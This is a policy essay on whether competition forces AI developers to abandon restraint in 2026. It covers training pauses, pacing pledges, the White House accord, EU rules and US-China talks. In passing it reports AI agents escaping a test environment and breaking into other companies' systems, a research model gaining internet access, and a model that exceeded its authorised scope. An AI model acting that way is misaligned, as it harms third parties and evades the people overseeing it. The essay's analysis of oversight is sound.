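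Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, such as security that keeps out hackers working for the most capable states. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

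This is the year's best evidence for competitive determinism, because a company that relies partly on its reputation for caution named rivalry as a reason for dropping a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. He considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation, but not a wrong one.

Anthropic's conduct that spring fits the determinist account less well. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic began waiting in the same month that it dropped its obligation to wait. A company without a commitment can abandon restraint more easily, but it can still hold back for other reasons.

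### What the companies stopped

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not commit anyone to stop anything. OpenAI endorsed it but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future", according to the company's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

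The companies did stop some work on their own over the following months:

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Riskier training exercises and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Other training |
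| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever its rival does. A company in that position would never stop alone, yet OpenAI stopped alone at least twice.

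OpenAI most likely had its own reasons to stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A developer whose agents break into other firms' networks can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so repairing its defences may benefit it even if every rival presses on. To that extent, the pauses are evidence against the advantage premise, because weak control had made OpenAI's position worse. They are evidence against the no-agreement premise only if the company gave up something it would otherwise have wanted to keep.

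The August measures did have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power on top of what the monitored models use, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. An extra 20 percent is expensive, but much smaller than the productivity gaps Syverson found between factories in the same industry. The estimate covers only automated monitoring, so it doesn't show what it would cost to have people check the same work.

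The September pause followed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, then repaired the weaknesses they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

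OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more in sales than either training pause. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a leading company can withhold a finished model, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, which any manufacturer might delay.

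### Agreement within nine hours

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

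*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This gives some support to the view that belief in a race helps sustain it, since each company could now see that its rivals at least claimed to want the same thing. But endorsements are easy to make, and Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later.

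The pledges may still have hurt the two companies commercially. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges unsettled some start-ups that buy the companies' models. A start-up that has built its product around regular improvements in Claude has reason to look for another supplier if those improvements slow.

Amodei also noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, because companies that agree to delay better products can look like a cartel. So part of what prevents an agreement is a rule that governments made and could relax for this purpose.

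The US government chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four promises requires a company to slow down.

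### Six weeks in a race measured in months

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. He adds that no incident prompted the change. That makes the delay better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures of its own systems.

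Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, so the real loss should be smaller. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves could slow the company for much longer than six weeks.

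Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But customers wouldn't have seen Anthropic's delayed model for months anyway, so those releases don't show what Anthropic lost by delaying it. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, though it later paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

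Tech Trenches doubts that the delay amounts to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The company had already described a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

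### Two readings of the record

A constructivist can point out that the AI companies under the most commercial pressure stopped work they could have continued. They stopped different things for different reasons, which suggests managers had some room to decide. People inside the companies helped push them to stop. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released.

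In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices persuaded them to join Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff rewards caution even where competition for customers does not. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has a stake in the conclusion.

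A determinist can reply that every pause with a known end was short and that the companies kept selling what they had. OpenAI resumed training within 11 days of its September pause. Amodei himself calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic withdrew its promise when it considered what it could commit to over several years rather than what it could manage for a few weeks.

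The pauses show that rivalry does not control a company from week to week, but few determinists believe it does. None lasted long enough to test the survival premise. The longest known case of restraint, in which Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, is more informative. Anthropic gave up much of its lead but remained one of the strongest companies in the industry, though it was able to wait partly because it was ahead.

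### Stopping training and supervising use

Pausing AI development is also different from keeping people in control of AI, and people could delegate a great deal to AI even if progress slowed. A lender that let a released model approve loans by itself on 20 September could still do so the next day, because OpenAI's pause did not affect that use. Conversely, a developer could train new models at full speed and still insist that a person review every important decision the models make.

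Some of the companies' measures bear on delegation within their own laboratories. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI saying it resumed "internal inference" as well as training on 1 October. Its staff had therefore done without their most capable models for 11 days, which is evidence that OpenAI could still take work back from its AI systems, at least briefly.

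Anthropic's 14-day rule bears more directly on the question of control. After training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study each model before developers use it to build the next one.

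The time a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose it makes research 25 percent faster. During a 14-day wait, a company using the old model does work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so it loses 2.8 days. Over a 75-day wait, it loses 15 days. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the company loses about nine days in the shorter wait and 50 in the longer one. A company therefore has the strongest reason to break the rule when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when the rule matters most.

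### Changing what competition rewards

A voluntary rule does not remove the temptation to break it. Anthropic can end the 14-day wait whenever it likes, just as it replaced its scaling policy in February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July. Frequent revision can be sensible in a fast-moving field, but a rival cannot safely slow down because of a policy that its author can quickly rewrite.

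If a law makes every developer lose the same 15 days, none falls behind another, and they have little reason to skip the wait as long as cheating is risky. Amodei made this point in November, writing that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." On the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

The European Union already has some binding powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If it could earn an extra €300 million by releasing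 a model before dealing with a serious risk, the early release would be profitable on average unless the chance of that fine exceeded 20 percent. Losing the European market altogether would be a stronger deterrent, but either threat works only if the Commission has enough expert staff to notice the breach.

The AI Act also regulates delegation directly. For high-risk uses, which include judging whether an individual can repay a loan, it requires people to be able to oversee the system and override or reverse its output. Under this rule, a European bank could not legally get ahead of its rivals by removing that power. However, EU lawmakers have postponed the requirement from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late and partly because of worries about Europe's competitiveness.

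American state laws require less. According to Anthropic, those in California and New York require developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A law requiring independent audits would go further by letting outsiders check whether a company had followed its plan. The White House accord promises such audits, but a company that skips one faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

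Liability can also help. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. In the earlier payroll example, a higher cost per fault made reviewed software more profitable than unreviewed. A court can raise that cost without knowing how many engineers a company should employ.

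David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. A $10 million annual audit would take 0.02 percent of a developer's $50 billion revenue but half of a start-up's $20 million revenue. The objection is strong against a rule that covers everyone but weaker against one limited to the most capable models, though such a rule could still discourage a newcomer from entering that market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, adds that Amodei does not say how to keep the regulator trustworthy.

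Rivalry can also prevent the law from being passed. In May President Trump declined to sign an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models. "We're leading China," he said, according to Fortune (2026), and he didn't want to get in the way of that. The version he signed in June cut the time allowed for each review from 90 days in a draft to 30, PPC Land reports. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed none of the laws Amodei wanted.

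### Washington and Beijing

The premise that no agreement restrains rivals is strongest between the United States and China, because no law binds developers in both countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead more.

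Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks this kind of lead is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. The two views are compatible, because a six-month lead can allow a delay of a few months but not one of ten years.

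In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and by November they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), also expected them to exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, which is more general, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

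This goes beyond the statement at Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, and it concerns delegation rather than the speed of development. But "major" and "involved" are vague, since an officer who launches 1,000 drones and lets them choose their targets has been involved in the operation. Neither account mentions inspections. The United States had tightened limits on advanced chips for China three days earlier, and on the day of the meeting Trump told other leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments evidently think they can agree on human control while continuing to compete, though neither appears to have given up a weapon or changed a procedure to do so.

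### What to watch for

Anthropic has said it will postpone pretraining again if its security isn't good enough by January. A second delay would be much better evidence of free choice than the first six weeks if Google and OpenAI release stronger models during it and outside evaluators confirm that work has stopped. If Anthropic instead starts on time without meeting its security goals and cites its rivals, that would support the determinist reading. Starting in January with the goals met would fit both readings.

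OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra could also be informative. If the company released the model after fixing the problem, that would look like ordinary quality control, but releasing much the same model soon after a rival overtook it would suggest that OpenAI had set aside its safety tests to compete.

The companies' reaction to a bill may reveal more than their essays do. A company willing to hold back if its rivals had to do the same should support a mandatory wait even when the details are inconvenient. If it instead praises the principle but lobbies to shorten the wait or exempt its own research, it probably values its lead more than joint restraint. If Congress passed such a law and developers obeyed it for several years without falling behind China, the no-agreement premise would be false for American companies, and weaker between the two countries than most people in Washington assume.

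The most useful evidence about delegation would come from inside the laboratories. A company could publish how much of its research AI leads, how much of that work people check, and how often they reverse it. If AI's share kept rising while the checks held steady, rivalry would be pushing the company to use AI without forcing it to give up control. If the checks shrank each time a competitor released a better model, determinists would have the kind of evidence that the pauses of 2026 could not provide.
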